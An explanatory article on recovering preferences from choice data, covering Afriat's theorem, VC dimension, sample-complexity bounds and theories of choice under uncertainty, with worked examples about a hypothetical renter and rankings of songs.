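# Recovering preferences from choice data with machine learning, and how much data each model class needs

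## What does it mean to recover a preference from choices?

Preference recovery means working out what someone prefers from a record of what they chose. Economists have studied it since the 1930s as "revealed preference", mostly in the context of shopping. Computer scientists later treated it as a machine learning problem, in which an algorithm fits a preference to a sample of choices. AI developers now rely on the same kind of inference when they train language models on people's comparisons of answers. The number of choices an analyst needs depends on what they want to recover and which preferences they are prepared to consider.

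Ines, a hypothetical renter, cares about monthly rent and commute time. Apartment A costs $1,200 and is 20 minutes from her work, B costs $1,000 and is 40 minutes away, and C costs $900 and is 60 minutes away. She chooses B when offered A or B, and again when offered B or C. An analyst wants to know which she would choose between A and C, and more generally how she trades rent against commute time.

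### Choice data, preferences and utility functions

Choice data record which option a person took from each set of available options. Ines's two answers are pairwise choices, the simplest form. If a letting agent had shown her all three apartments at once and she had taken B, that would have been a single choice from a menu, and it would have given the same information, that B is at least as good as A and C. A ranking gives more information, since ranking three options compares three pairs and ranking ten compares 45. Economists have worked longest with purchases under a budget, in which a shopper has a sum to spend at given prices and buys a bundle, meaning some quantity of each good. One purchase gives a comparison between the chosen bundle and every other bundle the shopper could have bought with the same money.

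A single choice does not rule out a tie. Ines took B over A, but she might have been just as happy with A. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017) calls this partial observability and treats each choice only as evidence that the chosen option is at least as good as the other.

A preference here is a relation between options in which one is at least as good as another. Theorists usually add two requirements. Completeness means that the relation covers every pair of options. Transitivity means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Both can be disputed. Against transitivity, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups,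 so each is as good as the next, yet the first and the last are plainly not equally good.

There is also an old disagreement about what a preference is. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most economists did not go that far and still think of a preference as an evaluation in someone's head, for which choices are evidence. The mathematics of fitting is the same under either view, but the view affects how far the fitted relation can be trusted as a guide to what someone wants. For example, a tenant who always takes the listing at the top of the page makes perfectly orderly choices, but those choices reflect the page's layout and not necessarily what the tenant wants.

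A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. Suppose Ines treats each minute of commuting as equivalent to $6 of monthly rent, so her utility is minus the rent minus 6 times the minutes. The first column of numbers below shows this utility. The second column doubles each of those numbers and adds 3,000, and the third preserves only their order.

| Apartment | Original utility | Doubled, plus 3,000 | Order only |
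|---|---|---|---|
| A ($1,200, 20 min) | −1,320 | 360 | 1 |
| B ($1,000, 40 min) | −1,240 | 520 | 3 |
| C ($900, 60 min) | −1,260 | 480 | 2 |

All three columns rank B first, C second and A last, so they imply the same choice from every pair and every menu. No amount of data on Ines's choices among these apartments could show which column is right. For example, the data couldn't show whether the gap between C and A is three times the gap between B and C, as in the first column, or equal to it, as in the third.

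Choices among gambles can distinguish some of these columns, provided that she ranks gambles by their average utility, as expected utility theory assumes. In the first column, C is exactly as good as a gamble that yields B with probability 75% and A otherwise, because 0.75 × (−1,240) + 0.25 × (−1,320) = −1,260. The probability is also 75% in the second column, but it is 50% in the third. Choices among gambles can therefore reject the third column, but they can never separate the first from the second, because those two differ only by a positive multiplier and an added constant, which don't change any comparison of averages.

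The analyst must also choose a set of candidate preferences, called the model class or, in learning theory, the hypothesis class. A small model class for Ines contains every utility function of the form −rent − w × minutes, where only the weight w is unknown. She chose B over A, declining to pay $200 to save 20 minutes, so w is at most 10. She chose B over C, paying $100 to save 20 minutes, so w is at least 5. Every weight from 5 to 10 fits both choices, but a weight of 6 implies that she would choose C over A, while a weight of 9 implies the reverse.

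A larger class might let a minute matter more on a long commute than on a short one. It would be more realistic but would need more data. With no restriction on the class, we can't recover a preference from choices because, as Chambers and colleagues point out, a person who is indifferent among all options could have made any choices.

### Prediction, the preference relation, and strengths of preference

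"Learning preferences" can refer to any of three aims, and a sample that is plenty for one may be useless for another.

Suppose a letting agent wants to predict which of the next two listings Ines will take. The agent succeeds if few predictions are wrong on the pairs that actually come up. If one apartment is both cheaper and closer in most pairs, almost any weight gives accurate predictions, so accurate prediction does not by itself show that the analyst has found Ines's preference.

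Recovering the preference relation is a larger task, since it covers every pair, including pairs that nobody will ever offer her. No finite sample settles all of them when there are infinitely many possible apartments, so theorists ask that the fitted preference approach the true one as the number of choices grows. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023), in *Recovering Utility*, make this concrete with a notion of closeness. If Ines strictly prefers one apartment to another, then any preference close enough to hers must rank those two, and apartments sufficiently similar to them, the same way. Their earlier paper gives a condition under which, with some technical assumptions, the fitted preference does approach the true one. The condition, called local strictness, is that whenever x is at least as good as y, there are options very near to x and y for which the preference is strict. This is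 a mild demand for apartments, because a few dollars off the rent will break any tie. Local strictness also rules out the preference that is indifferent among everything.

The third aim is to recover utilities, or strengths of preference, such as how much better B is than C or how averse someone is to risk. This is harder still, because many utility functions describe the same choices. Chambers and colleagues argue that it is not enough to show that a utility is identified, meaning that unlimited data would fix it uniquely, up to changes that no choice could reveal. Decision theorists often stop there. The counterexample Chambers and colleagues give can be adapted to the apartments by dividing the correct utilities in the first column by k and adding 10. With k at 1,000, the three apartments score 8.68, 8.76 and 8.74. With k at 1,000,000, they score 9.99868, 9.99876 and 9.99874. The order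 is correct for every k, but as k grows all three scores approach 10, and the limiting utility function describes someone who is indifferent between the apartments.

Even when the overall size of the utilities is fixed, the estimated preferences can converge on the true one without the estimated utilities converging on the true utility. Chambers and colleagues prevent this in the settings they study by using gambles over sums of money, for which everyone can agree in advance that more is better. They set the utility of the smallest sum at 0 and of the largest at 1. For a broad family of theories of choice under uncertainty, the estimated utilities then converge on the true utility if the estimated preferences converge on the true preference.

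### Afriat's theorem

The oldest work on choice data is about whether a person's choices can be rationalized, meaning that they are consistent with maximizing some utility function. Afriat's *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data* (1964) gave the classic answer for purchases under a budget. The theorem is usually dated 1967, when the paper appeared in a journal.

A constant utility function rationalizes any set of purchases, so we need to restrict the preferences we consider. We assume that for any bundle, the shopper prefers some other bundle close to it. If she bought bundle x when bundle y cost no more, then x must be at least as good as y. If y cost strictly less, x must be strictly better, because she could have afforded a bundle near y that was better than y. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that no cycle of these comparisons include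 a strict one.

Two purchases can be enough to show that no utility function that rises with quantity fits a shopper's choices. Suppose bread costs 1 and cheese costs 2, and she spends 5 on one loaf and two cheeses when two loaves and one cheese would have cost 4. The prices then swap, and she spends 5 on two loaves and one cheese when one loaf and two cheeses would have cost 4. To fit both purchases, the function would have to rank each bundle strictly above the other, which is impossible.

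It is obvious that a utility maximizer who always wants a little more will satisfy GARP. Afriat's contribution was the converse. In the version that Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, set out, any finite record of purchases that satisfies GARP can be rationalized by a utility function that is continuous, strictly increasing in quantities, and concave (roughly, further units of a good add no more than earlier ones did). The proof builds the function. Write xₜ for the bundle bought on occasion t and pₜ for the prices. The analyst looks for a utility level vₜ for each purchase, and a positive number λₜ for what an extra unit of money was worth at the time, such that for every pair of occasions

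vₛ ≤ vₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ).

When the choices satisfy GARP, such numbers exist, and a computer can find them by linear programming. The utility of any bundle x is then the smallest value of vₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ) across all occasions t.

Assuming that a shopper's utility function is concave places no extra restriction on a finite set of choices, even though the shopper's real preference might not have that shape. Polisson and Renou (2016), in *Afriat's Theorem and Samuelson's 'Eternal Darkness'*, attribute this to the freedom to relabel utilities. The numbers assigned to a finite list of bundles only have to be in the right order, so the analyst can make the gaps between them shrink quickly towards the top and fit a concave function through them. Under expected utility, the analyst can't choose the spacing freely, so concavity is a restriction that data can refute.

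The same freedom is why a perfect fit may predict badly. Polisson and Renou work through a consumer who makes three purchases, here again of bread and cheese:

| Purchase | Price of bread, cheese | Loaves, cheeses bought | v | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 4, 1 | 3/4 | 1/8 |
| 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

The budget for purchase 1 would have covered either of the other bundles, the budget for purchase 2 would have covered bundle 3, and the budget for purchase 3 would have covered neither of the others. The revealed preferences therefore contain no cycle, so GARP holds, and the v and λ in the table satisfy all the inequalities. The inequalities still hold if only the first and third λ are changed, to 1/16 and 15/16. The original and altered numbers give two different utility functions, both increasing and concave, and both rationalize all three purchases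 without error. If both prices are 1 and the consumer has 5 to spend, the original function predicts two loaves and three cheeses, while the altered one predicts one loaf and four cheeses.

Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2012) point out in *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference* that rationalizing is easier than learning. They add that a utility function of Afriat's kind takes as long to write down as the purchases it was built from. Because it doesn't compress the data, it tends to overfit, matching chance features of the sample.

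### What it takes to have learned something

To predict future choices from past ones, the analyst needs some link between them. Learning theory assumes that choice problems are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, which the analyst need not know. For Ines, the draws might come from whatever process puts pairs of apartments on a listings site. The pairs she has already chosen from, together with her choices, are the training sample. A fitted preference then acts as a classifier that sorts each new pair into "takes the first" or "takes the second". Its error is the probability that it misclassifies a new pair drawn from the same distribution.

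*Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences* (Balcan, Daniely and colleagues, 2014) uses the standard definition of success, which has two tolerances. ε is the largest error the analyst will accept, and δ is the acceptable probability of exceeding it. Both are necessary because a sample can be uninformative by chance. If every pair Ines saw happened to include one apartment that was both cheaper and closer, her answers would contain no information about w, however many she gave. With ε at 5% and δ at 1%, the analyst wants a procedure that, for at least 99% of samples, yields a preference that is wrong on at most 5% of new pairs.

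The sample complexity of a model class is the smallest number of observed choices that lets some procedure guarantee this, whichever member of the class is the true one and whatever the distribution of choice problems. Because this number covers the worst case, an analyst with a favorable distribution may need far fewer choices. The guarantee doesn't extend to a different distribution, so it would no longer apply if Ines moved to a city where every commute is over an hour.

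So far Ines has made no mistakes, but real people misread a listing or choose in a hurry, and then perhaps no preference in the class fits every choice. The natural response is to fit by least error, choosing the preference that agrees with the most observed choices. Chambers and colleagues analyse this estimator assuming that a person takes the preferred option with a probability that exceeds one half by at least some fixed margin. The analyst need not know how the chance of a mistake varies from pair to pair.

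A model can be well-specified even when the choices contain such mistakes. Its class must contain the process that produced the choices, which means both the preference and the kind of error. If no member of the class matches that process, the model is misspecified. Learning theorists call this the agnostic case, and they aim only for an error within ε of the lowest that any member of the class could achieve.

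Suppose Ines actually refuses any commute over 45 minutes, whatever the rent. Given a choice between A and a new apartment D, which rents for $600 a month and has a 50-minute commute, she takes A. In the one-weight class, that choice requires w to be at least 20, because she pays $600 more a month to save 30 minutes, but her earlier choice of B over A requires w to be at most 10. Of her three choices, a weight of 8 gets only A over D wrong, and a weight of 25 gets only B over A wrong. Which weight predicts her choices better depends on how many listings like D the site carries, and neither represents her 45-minute limit.

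## Why does a richer class of preferences need more data?

A larger model class can represent Ines's 45-minute limit, which no single weight could. Suppose the analyst allows every combination of a weight w and a longest acceptable commute. This class fits all three of her choices. The limit must be at least 40 minutes, since she took B, and less than 50, since she turned down D despite the low rent. The weight must still be at most 10. In the smaller class, her choice of B over C also meant that w was at least 5. That choice no longer constrains w, because C's 60-minute commute is over the limit and rules C out at any rent. The analyst therefore knows less about how Ines trades rent against time, even with a more realistic class and one more choice than before.

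A richer class contains more preferences that could explain the observed choices, so it generally takes more data to rule out the wrong ones. Many of the added preferences make no practical difference, though, because they imply the same choices as preferences already in the class. Learning theorists have therefore looked for measures of richness that count only differences that affect choices.

### Shattering and the VC dimension

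A preference acts as a classifier of pairs, so the general theory of classifiers that Vapnik and Chervonenkis began in the 1970s also applies to preferences.

A model class shatters a set of choice problems if, for every possible pattern of answers, some member of the class produces that pattern. Two pairwise questions have four patterns of answers, and ten have 1,024. The VC dimension of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters. If there is no largest set, the dimension is infinite.

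The one-weight class for Ines has a VC dimension of 1. Her choice between A and B shows whether she values a minute at more than $10, and her choice between B and C shows whether she values it at more than $5. Either answer to each question is possible on its own, but no weight is both above 10 and below 5. Any two questions, whatever the rents and commutes, have a combination of answers that no weight can produce.

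Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, motivate the VC dimension with a story about a theorist, Alice, and a journal editor, Bob. Alice gives a subject a questionnaire and reports that her theory fits every answer. Bob should be unimpressed if her theory shatters the questionnaire, because it would then have fitted any answers. The VC dimension is the length of the longest questionnaire that the theory shatters. If Alice's questionnaire is longer than that, Bob knows that some answers would have refuted her theory.

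Basu and Echenique's example of a class with a small dimension needs a correction. A single-peaked preference on a line, such as one over room temperatures, has one best point, and options get worse in either direction from it. They claim that the class of these preferences cannot shatter any two problems. That is true if only the distance from the best point matters. Someone who prefers 16°C to 26°C must then have an ideal below 21°C, and someone who prefers 22°C to 20°C must have an ideal above 21°C, so nobody can hold both preferences.

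Their definition, however, also admits people who mind heat more than cold. Someone whose ideal is 22°C, but who finds cool rooms tolerable and hot ones unbearable, prefers 22°C to 20°C and also 16°C to 26°C. The class shatters any number of pairs centered on 21°C, such as 20 or 22, 19 or 23, and 18 or 24. Any pattern of answers is possible for someone whose ideal is 21°C and who likes both temperatures in each pair less than both temperatures in every pair closer to 21°C, because either temperature within a pair can then be the better one. Dropping the symmetry assumption therefore raises the VC dimension from 1 to infinity.

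The class of all complete and transitive preferences on a line also has infinite VC dimension. Basu and Echenique show this with questions about pairs of options, where no option appears in more than one pair. Transitivity only connects questions that share options, so any answers to these questions are consistent with some preference. Blumer and colleagues proved in 1989 that, leaving aside a technical condition, an analyst can guarantee accurate prediction from a large enough sample, whatever the distribution of questions, if and only if the class has finite VC dimension. Completeness and transitivity are therefore not enough to make preferences over infinitely many options learnable in this sense.

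### The case of 100 items

With finitely many items, the number of rankings is finite too, and simple counting gives a sample size that suffices. Suppose that the choices contain no mistakes and that the true preference belongs to a class H with |H| members. Consider one member whose error is above ε. Each random question has a chance of more than ε of exposing it, so it agrees with all n observed choices with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). The class has at most |H| such members, so the probability that any of them survives is below |H|e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ and solving for n gives

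n = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

After that many choices, with probability at least 1 − δ, every member of the class that fits them all has an error of at most ε. The required sample size depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates, so squaring that number only doubles the part of the sample size that depends on it.

Suppose the items are 100 songs, with ε at 10% and δ at 5%. There are 100! possible rankings without ties, and the natural logarithm of 100! is about 364. Adding ln 20, which is about 3, and dividing by 0.1 gives about 3,700 comparisons. If the analyst doesn't assume transitivity, all 2^4,950 patterns of answers to the 4,950 possible pairs are allowed. The natural logarithm of 2^4,950 is about 3,431, so the same formula gives about 34,300 comparisons.

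The formula gives 34,300 comparisons for only 4,950 pairs partly because the pairs are drawn at random, so some recur many times before others appear at all. The formula is also conservative. If every pair is equally likely, about 11,400 draws leave only a tenth of the pairs unseen on average, and a record of the answers is then about 90% accurate even if every guess about an unseen pair is wrong.

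The VC dimensions of the two classes are further apart than these sample sizes. Salant (2007), in *On the learnability of majority rule*, credits Gil Kalai with the result that rankings of N items have a VC dimension of N − 1, which is 99 for the songs. *Semantic Sort* (2013), which concerns rankings of word pairs by how related the words are, gives a proof with a graph. Applied to the songs, each song is a dot and each question is a line between two dots. If the lines never form a closed loop, some ranking agrees with any set of answers. If they do form a loop, such as A or B, B or C, and C or A, the answers can put A over B, B over C and C over A, and no ranking agrees with all three. A graph with 100 dots can have at most 99 lines without a loop, for example the 99 questions that compare one song with each of the others. Without transitivity, the class allows any pattern of answers around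 a loop, so it shatters all 4,950 pairs.

An analyst who knows something about the songs can do much better. Suppose each song has scores on five attributes, such as tempo and loudness, and the listener's utility is a weighted sum of the scores. Each choice then depends only on the sign of the weighted sum of the five score differences between the two songs. *On the Learnability of Multilabel Ranking* (2023) uses the standard result that classifiers of this form have a VC dimension equal to the number of attributes. The dimension can't be 6, because six questions give six lists of five differences, and these are always linearly dependent. We can therefore multiply the lists by constants, not all zero, so that they add up to zero. The six weighted sums, multiplied by the same constants, must then also add up to zero. At least one pattern of answers would make that total positive, so no weights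 produce it. The dimension is at most 5, and it could be lower if, say, tempo and loudness always rise together in these 100 songs.

There are infinitely many possible weights, so the formula for finite classes doesn't apply directly. But many sets of weights give the same answers. Salant quotes a lemma, due to Sauer and to Shelah and Perles, that bounds the number of distinct patterns. On m problems, a class with VC dimension d produces at most

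C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d)

patterns, where C(m, i) is the number of ways to pick i problems out of m. For large m this grows like m to the power d, far more slowly than 2 to the power m. With d at 5 and m at 4,950, the limit is about 2.5 × 10^16 patterns. Its logarithm is about 38, so about 410 comparisons suffice.

Salant studies a class that lies between rankings and arbitrary patterns. In this class, each of three committee members has a ranking, and the committee chooses from each pair by majority vote. The class also describes one person who takes whichever option wins on at least two of three criteria. The table compares the four classes for 100 items, with the same ε and δ as before.

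| Model class | VC dimension | Comparisons that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of five attributes | at most 5 | about 410 |
| Any ranking | 99 | about 3,700 |
| Majority of three rankings | 294 to 1,574 | about 10,900 |
| Any pattern of answers | 4,950 | about 34,300 |

The committee class is only moderately harder to predict than a ranking, but it can be far harder to learn exactly. A teacher who knows a ranking of 100 songs can convey it with 99 examples, each showing one song chosen over the next one down. For a committee of three, Salant shows that the teacher may need all 4,950 pairs, because even if the committee's choices follow a ranking on every pair but one, the members' rankings might reverse the last pair. A learner who tolerates some error can ignore that possibility, and the number of random examples needed still grows only in proportion to the number of items.

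Kalai (2003), in *Learnability and rationality of choice*, proved a similar result for choices from menus of any size. He calls a choice function rationalizable if some ranking of the N alternatives explains its choice from every menu. He showed that the class of rationalizable choice functions is learnable from a number of examples proportional to N, and that this is optimal among classes that are invariant under permutations of the alternatives. Invariance means that if we swap the names of the alternatives, every choice function in the class turns into one that is also in the class, so the analyst can't be using any information about what the alternatives are. The five-attribute class isn't invariant, because it depends on each song's scores, so its VC dimension can be far below 99.

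### The general bounds

Without noise or misspecification, the best possible sample size for a class of VC dimension d is of order

(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

where "of order" means up to a constant multiplier. To see why the analyst can't do better in the worst case, take d questions that the class shatters. Suppose that one of them comes up nearly all the time and the rest share a probability of a few times ε. The analyst then sees one of the rare questions only about once in every 1/ε draws, and needs about d/ε draws to see most of them. The answers seen so far are no help with the others, because the class allows every pattern.

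Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, first proved that this many choices are also enough for a particular learning procedure. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard of success with tolerances δ and ε.) An analyst who picks any preference that fits the data has a weaker guarantee, in which d is multiplied by ln(1/ε). Chase and Prasad (2018), in *Learning Time Dependent Choice*, give both bounds. Basu and Echenique state the smaller one as if it held for every learning rule that works, which is too strong. The difference is modest in most applications, since ln(1/ε) is about 2.3 when ε is 10% and about 6.9 when it is 0.1%.

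Hanneke's procedure fits a classifier to each of many overlapping subsamples and then takes a majority vote. Larsen (2022) showed in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* that bagging, a much older and simpler method, is also optimal. Bagging draws the subsamples at random and needs far fewer of them.

Voting can combine transitive preferences into a prediction that is not transitive. If three subsamples lead to the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, a majority puts A over B, B over C and C over A. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound*, distinguish proper learners, which always return a member of the class, from improper ones such as Hanneke's. For some classes, every proper learner needs the extra logarithmic factor. An analyst who wants a preference relation, and not just accurate predictions, may therefore need somewhat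 more data.

Noise and misspecification cost much more. In the worst case, the sample size is of order

(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε².

Without noise, a single contrary choice eliminates a candidate, but with noise every candidate gets some choices wrong, and the analyst must find the one with the lowest error rate. An error rate measured on n choices is typically off by about 1/√n, so telling apart two candidates whose error rates differ by ε takes about 1/ε² choices. Reducing ε from 10% to 1% therefore multiplies the required sample by about 100 with noise, compared with about 10 without it. In the noisy case, picking the candidate with the fewest errors on the sample requires as few choices as any method can, up to a constant factor.

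A person can also be perfectly consistent without matching any member of the class, as Ines was with her 45-minute limit. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) study this kind of misspecification without noise. They find that the required sample size depends on the class's diameter, K, which is the largest number of questions on which any two members disagree. When K is finite, the sample size needs to grow only like 1/ε, and its main term is K^(1/3) d^(2/3)/ε, leaving out logarithmic factors. For the 100 songs, K is 4,950, since a ranking and its reverse disagree on every pair. At an ε of 1%, that term is about 36,000, whereas d/ε² is 990,000. Both figures leave out constants, so they are useful for comparing growth rates but not for planning a study's sample size.

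The saving comes from memorization. The analyst fits a ranking by minimizing error, then uses the recorded answer for any pair in the sample and the ranking for all other pairs. Memorization can't help much if questions almost never repeat. Rents and commutes can take infinitely many values, so Ines's one-weight class has infinite diameter. As Ben-David and colleagues explain, earlier work had shown that when the diameter is infinite, the sample must grow like 1/ε² in the worst case.

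### Why not count parameters?

In the song example, the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters, but this isn't true of every model. A weighted sum of five attributes has five weights and a dimension of at most 5. A utility function over 100 songs has 100 numbers, and rankings of those songs have a dimension of 99. Basu and Echenique point out that some models with a single parameter have infinite dimension.

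A formula with few parameters can still be hard to learn. The usual example, which nobody would propose as a theory of taste, uses a sine wave. Suppose that someone's utility for an amount x is sin(ωx), where ω is the only unknown parameter, and that we offer them 0.1 or nothing, 0.01 or nothing, and 0.001 or nothing. They take the amount when the sine is positive. If ω is 101π, they take 0.1, refuse 0.01 and take 0.001. Every other pattern of answers also has a value of ω that produces it, however many further amounts (0.0001, 0.00001 and so on) we add to the list, because increasing ω makes the wave oscillate as fast as needed.

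A model can also have many parameters but a low VC dimension. An analyst could replace the weight on each of the five attributes with the sum of 200 weights. The new model would have 1,000 parameters, but it could represent exactly the same preferences as the original, so its VC dimension would still be at most 5.

### Guarantees for the worst distribution of questions

VC dimension bounds cover the worst case, so the sample must be large enough even for a distribution with many rare questions that matter. A class with infinite VC dimension has no sample size that works for all distributions, but an analyst may still predict well under the distribution they face. Neural networks, for example, often generalize well despite a very large VC dimension.

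Choosing the questions can help even more. An analyst who wants to rank 100 songs could insert them into a list one at a time, comparing each new song with the middle song in the list, then with the middle song of the half it belongs in, and so on. If the listener makes no mistakes, this recovers the full ranking in at most 573 questions, compared with the 3,700 random ones that guarantee 90% accuracy. Chase and Prasad found a similar advantage for choices between payments spread over time, where even a simple method that could ask about any pair had much better guarantees than methods that could only choose among randomly drawn pairs.

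The bounds also assume that questions are independent. Salant notes that this is doubtful for a legislature, which often votes on a new proposal against the status quo. The status quo is whatever won the previous vote, so each question depends on the last answer.

### Rademacher complexity and covering numbers

Rademacher complexity measures how rich a class is on the questions the analyst faces. To compute it, the analyst replaces the real answers to n questions with coin flips, finds the member of the class that agrees with the most flips, and subtracts the share it gets wrong from the share it gets right. The Rademacher complexity is the average of this difference over many repetitions. It is 1 if the class can match any pattern of answers, and 0 if the class contains only one preference. For rankings of the 100 songs, it is at most about 0.44 with 3,700 questions, so the best ranking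 matches no more than about 72% of the coin flips on average. With 100,000 questions, that limit falls to 54%. With probability at least 1 − δ, every member of the class has a true error no higher than its error on the sample plus the Rademacher complexity plus √(ln(1/δ)/2n). A class of VC dimension d has a complexity of at most a constant times √(d/n), which again gives a sample size of order d/ε². But the complexity can be much lower when the distribution of questions is favorable, and it can be useful even when d is infinite.

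Covering numbers extend the counting argument to infinite classes. The analyst replaces the class with a finite list, chosen so that every member of the class is within some distance r of an entry on the list. The covering number is the length of the shortest such list. If Ines's weight lies between 0 and 20, 20 weights at 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 19.5 cover the class to within 0.5. With five unknown weights in the same range, a list built this way has 20⁵, or 3.2 million, entries. The logarithm of that number is only about 15, and it grows in proportion to the number of weights. The analyst can then use the logarithm of the covering number in place of ln|H|, with an allowance for the gap between the true preference and the nearest one on the list. Utility functions with no fixed formula need much longer lists. If the analyst assumes only that utility doesn't change too steeply with any of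 five attributes, the logarithm of the covering number grows like (1/r)⁵, so halving r multiplies it by about 32.

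## How many choices do theories of decision under uncertainty and over time need?

Ines knew the rent and commute of every apartment she considered, but many choices depend on things the chooser doesn't know. Economists have several theories of how people make such choices, and Basu and Echenique worked out the VC dimension of three of them. With ten possible outcomes, the dimension is about 10 for the simplest theory, at least 252 for one of its generalizations, and infinite for the other.

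### The Ellsberg paradox and the theories it prompted

An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball. A state of the world is one way the uncertainty could turn out, so the draw has three states, one for each color. An act is a list of payoffs, one for each state. A bet of $100 on red is the act that pays $100 if the ball is red and nothing otherwise.

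In expected utility theory, a person assigns a probability to each state and takes the act with the highest average payoff. The analyst has to infer these probabilities from her choices. Basu and Echenique assume that she is risk neutral, so she values a sure $50 as much as an even chance of $100.

In a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, people would rather bet on red than on black, but on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No probabilities fit both choices, because preferring red to black implies that red is more likely, and adding yellow to both bets can't reverse that. People seem to prefer bets with known odds.

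Max–min expected utility explains this by giving the person a set of probability assignments, called priors. She judges each act by the prior that gives it the lowest expected utility. Suppose she is sure that red has probability 1/3 but thinks that black could have any probability from 1/4 to 5/12. At worst, a bet on red wins with probability 1/3 and a bet on black with probability 1/4, while a bet on "red or yellow" wins with probability 7/12 and a bet on "black or yellow" with probability 2/3. She therefore makes both of Ellsberg's choices.

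Choquet expected utility instead gives a weight to every event, meaning every set of states. The impossible event weighs 0, the certain event weighs 1, and no event weighs less than an event it contains. But when two events can't both happen, the weight of "one or the other" need not equal the sum of their weights. Black and yellow might weigh 1/4 each while "black or yellow" weighs 2/3. To value an act, the person starts with its lowest payoff and adds each step up to the next payoff, multiplied by the weight of the event that she gets at least that higher payoff. If an act pays $10 on red, $40 on black and $100 on yellow, its value is 10 + 30 × 2/3 + 60 × 1/4 = $45. The max–min chooser above would also value it at $45. The two theories overlap, but neither contains the other.

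The theories differ in how much of the independence axiom they keep. This axiom requires that if x is at least as good as y, the ranking stays the same when we mix both acts in the same proportion with any third act z. Expected utility keeps the whole axiom. Choquet requires it only when the states rank in the same order by payoff under all three acts, and max–min only when z pays the same in every state. With a weaker axiom, we can infer less about other choices from each one we observe.

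### Expected utility

An expected utility maximizer chooses x over y when the expected value of x − y is at least zero. Each choice therefore depends on the sign of a weighted sum, as with the songs with five attributes, but here the weights are probabilities. This means the VC dimension is at most the number of states, n, and Basu and Echenique state that it is exactly n.

The correct number is n − 1. Their proof uses n questions, each offering a choice between a bet that pays $1 if a particular state occurs and a sure payment of $1/n. No one can turn down all n bets, because every state would need a probability below 1/n and the probabilities couldn't add up to 1. If we drop one question, every pattern of answers becomes possible, because the state left out can take whatever probability remains. No other set of n questions allows every pattern either, because each answer depends on a linear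 function of the probabilities, and only n − 1 of those probabilities are free. With two states, for example, only one probability is free, and two questions divide its range into at most three parts, which is too few for four patterns of answers.

Basu and Echenique also show that the dimension is still at most n + 1 if they assume only that a preference is complete, transitive and satisfies independence. The proof treats each question's difference x − y as a point in n-dimensional space. By Radon's theorem, any n + 2 such points can be split into two groups such that some average of one group equals some average of the other. A person cannot choose x in every question of one group and y in every question of the other, because independence would then make the shared average both at least as good as a difference of zero and worse than it.

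### Choquet expected utility

Suppose a bet pays 50 cents if an event occurs and loses 50 cents if it doesn't. A Choquet chooser accepts when the event's weight is at least 1/2. With ten states, 252 events consist of exactly five states. None of them contains another, so the rule that an event can't weigh less than one it contains doesn't constrain how their weights compare. We can give a weight of 1/2 to any subset of the 252 events and 1/3 to the rest, with 0 for smaller events and 1 for larger ones. The theory therefore shatters all 252 bets, whereas an expected utility maximizer's ten probabilities would fix all 252 weights. With 20 states, the same construction shows that the theory shatters 184,756 bets.

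The dimension can't be much larger than this. The Choquet value of an act is a sum of event weights, each multiplied by a known amount, as in the $45 example. Choquet expected utility is therefore like expected utility with events in place of states, and n states give 2ⁿ events. Basu and Echenique use this to bound the dimension by 2ⁿ + 1, which is 1,025 for ten states.

### Max–min expected utility

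With two states, a set of priors is a range of values for one probability, so the only unknowns are the two ends of the range. The VC dimension is 2 in this case, but it is infinite with three states.

The table below shows why, using three bets that a person can accept or decline. Each column heading gives a bet's payoffs in dollars in the three states, and the entries below it give the bet's expected value under three priors.

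| Prior | Bet A (4, 15, −3) | Bet B (8, 12, −4) | Bet C (12, 7, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33%, 3%, 64% | −0.15 | 0.44 | 2.25 |
| 14%, 14%, 72% | 0.50 | −0.08 | 0.50 |
| 2%, 26%, 72% | 1.82 | 0.40 | −0.10 |

A max–min chooser declines a bet if any of her priors gives it a negative expected value. Each prior in the table leads her to decline exactly one bet, so we can produce any pattern of answers by giving her one prior for each bet she declines. A chooser who declines none could have the single prior that gives all three states equal probability.

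We can add as many bets as we like. A, B and C are the bets with r equal to 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 in the family that pays 16r, 16(1 − r²) and −16r(1 − r). For any finite list of bets from this family, each bet has a prior that rules it out and none of the others, because the bets lie on a curve that bulges outward and so none is an average of the others. Basu and Echenique prove the general result with a curve of this kind. If there are more than three states, the person can ignore the extra ones. The dimension is already infinite for Ellsberg's urn, which has three colors.

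They conclude that the analyst can't learn a max–min preference, however many choices the subject makes. As with any class of infinite dimension, this holds only if the guarantee must cover every distribution of questions. Chambers and colleagues show that enough choices recover variational preferences, which include max–min preferences, when payoffs are in money.

### What the dimensions mean for sample size

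The table uses the general bound for choices without error, (d + ln(1/δ))/ε, with ε and δ set to 5% and the constant multiplier omitted.

| Theory | Dimension, 10 states | Choices, 10 states | Dimension, 20 states | Choices, 20 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 9 | 240 | 19 | 440 |
| Choquet | 252 to 1,025 | 5,100 to 20,600 | 184,756 to 1,048,577 | 3.7 to 21 million |
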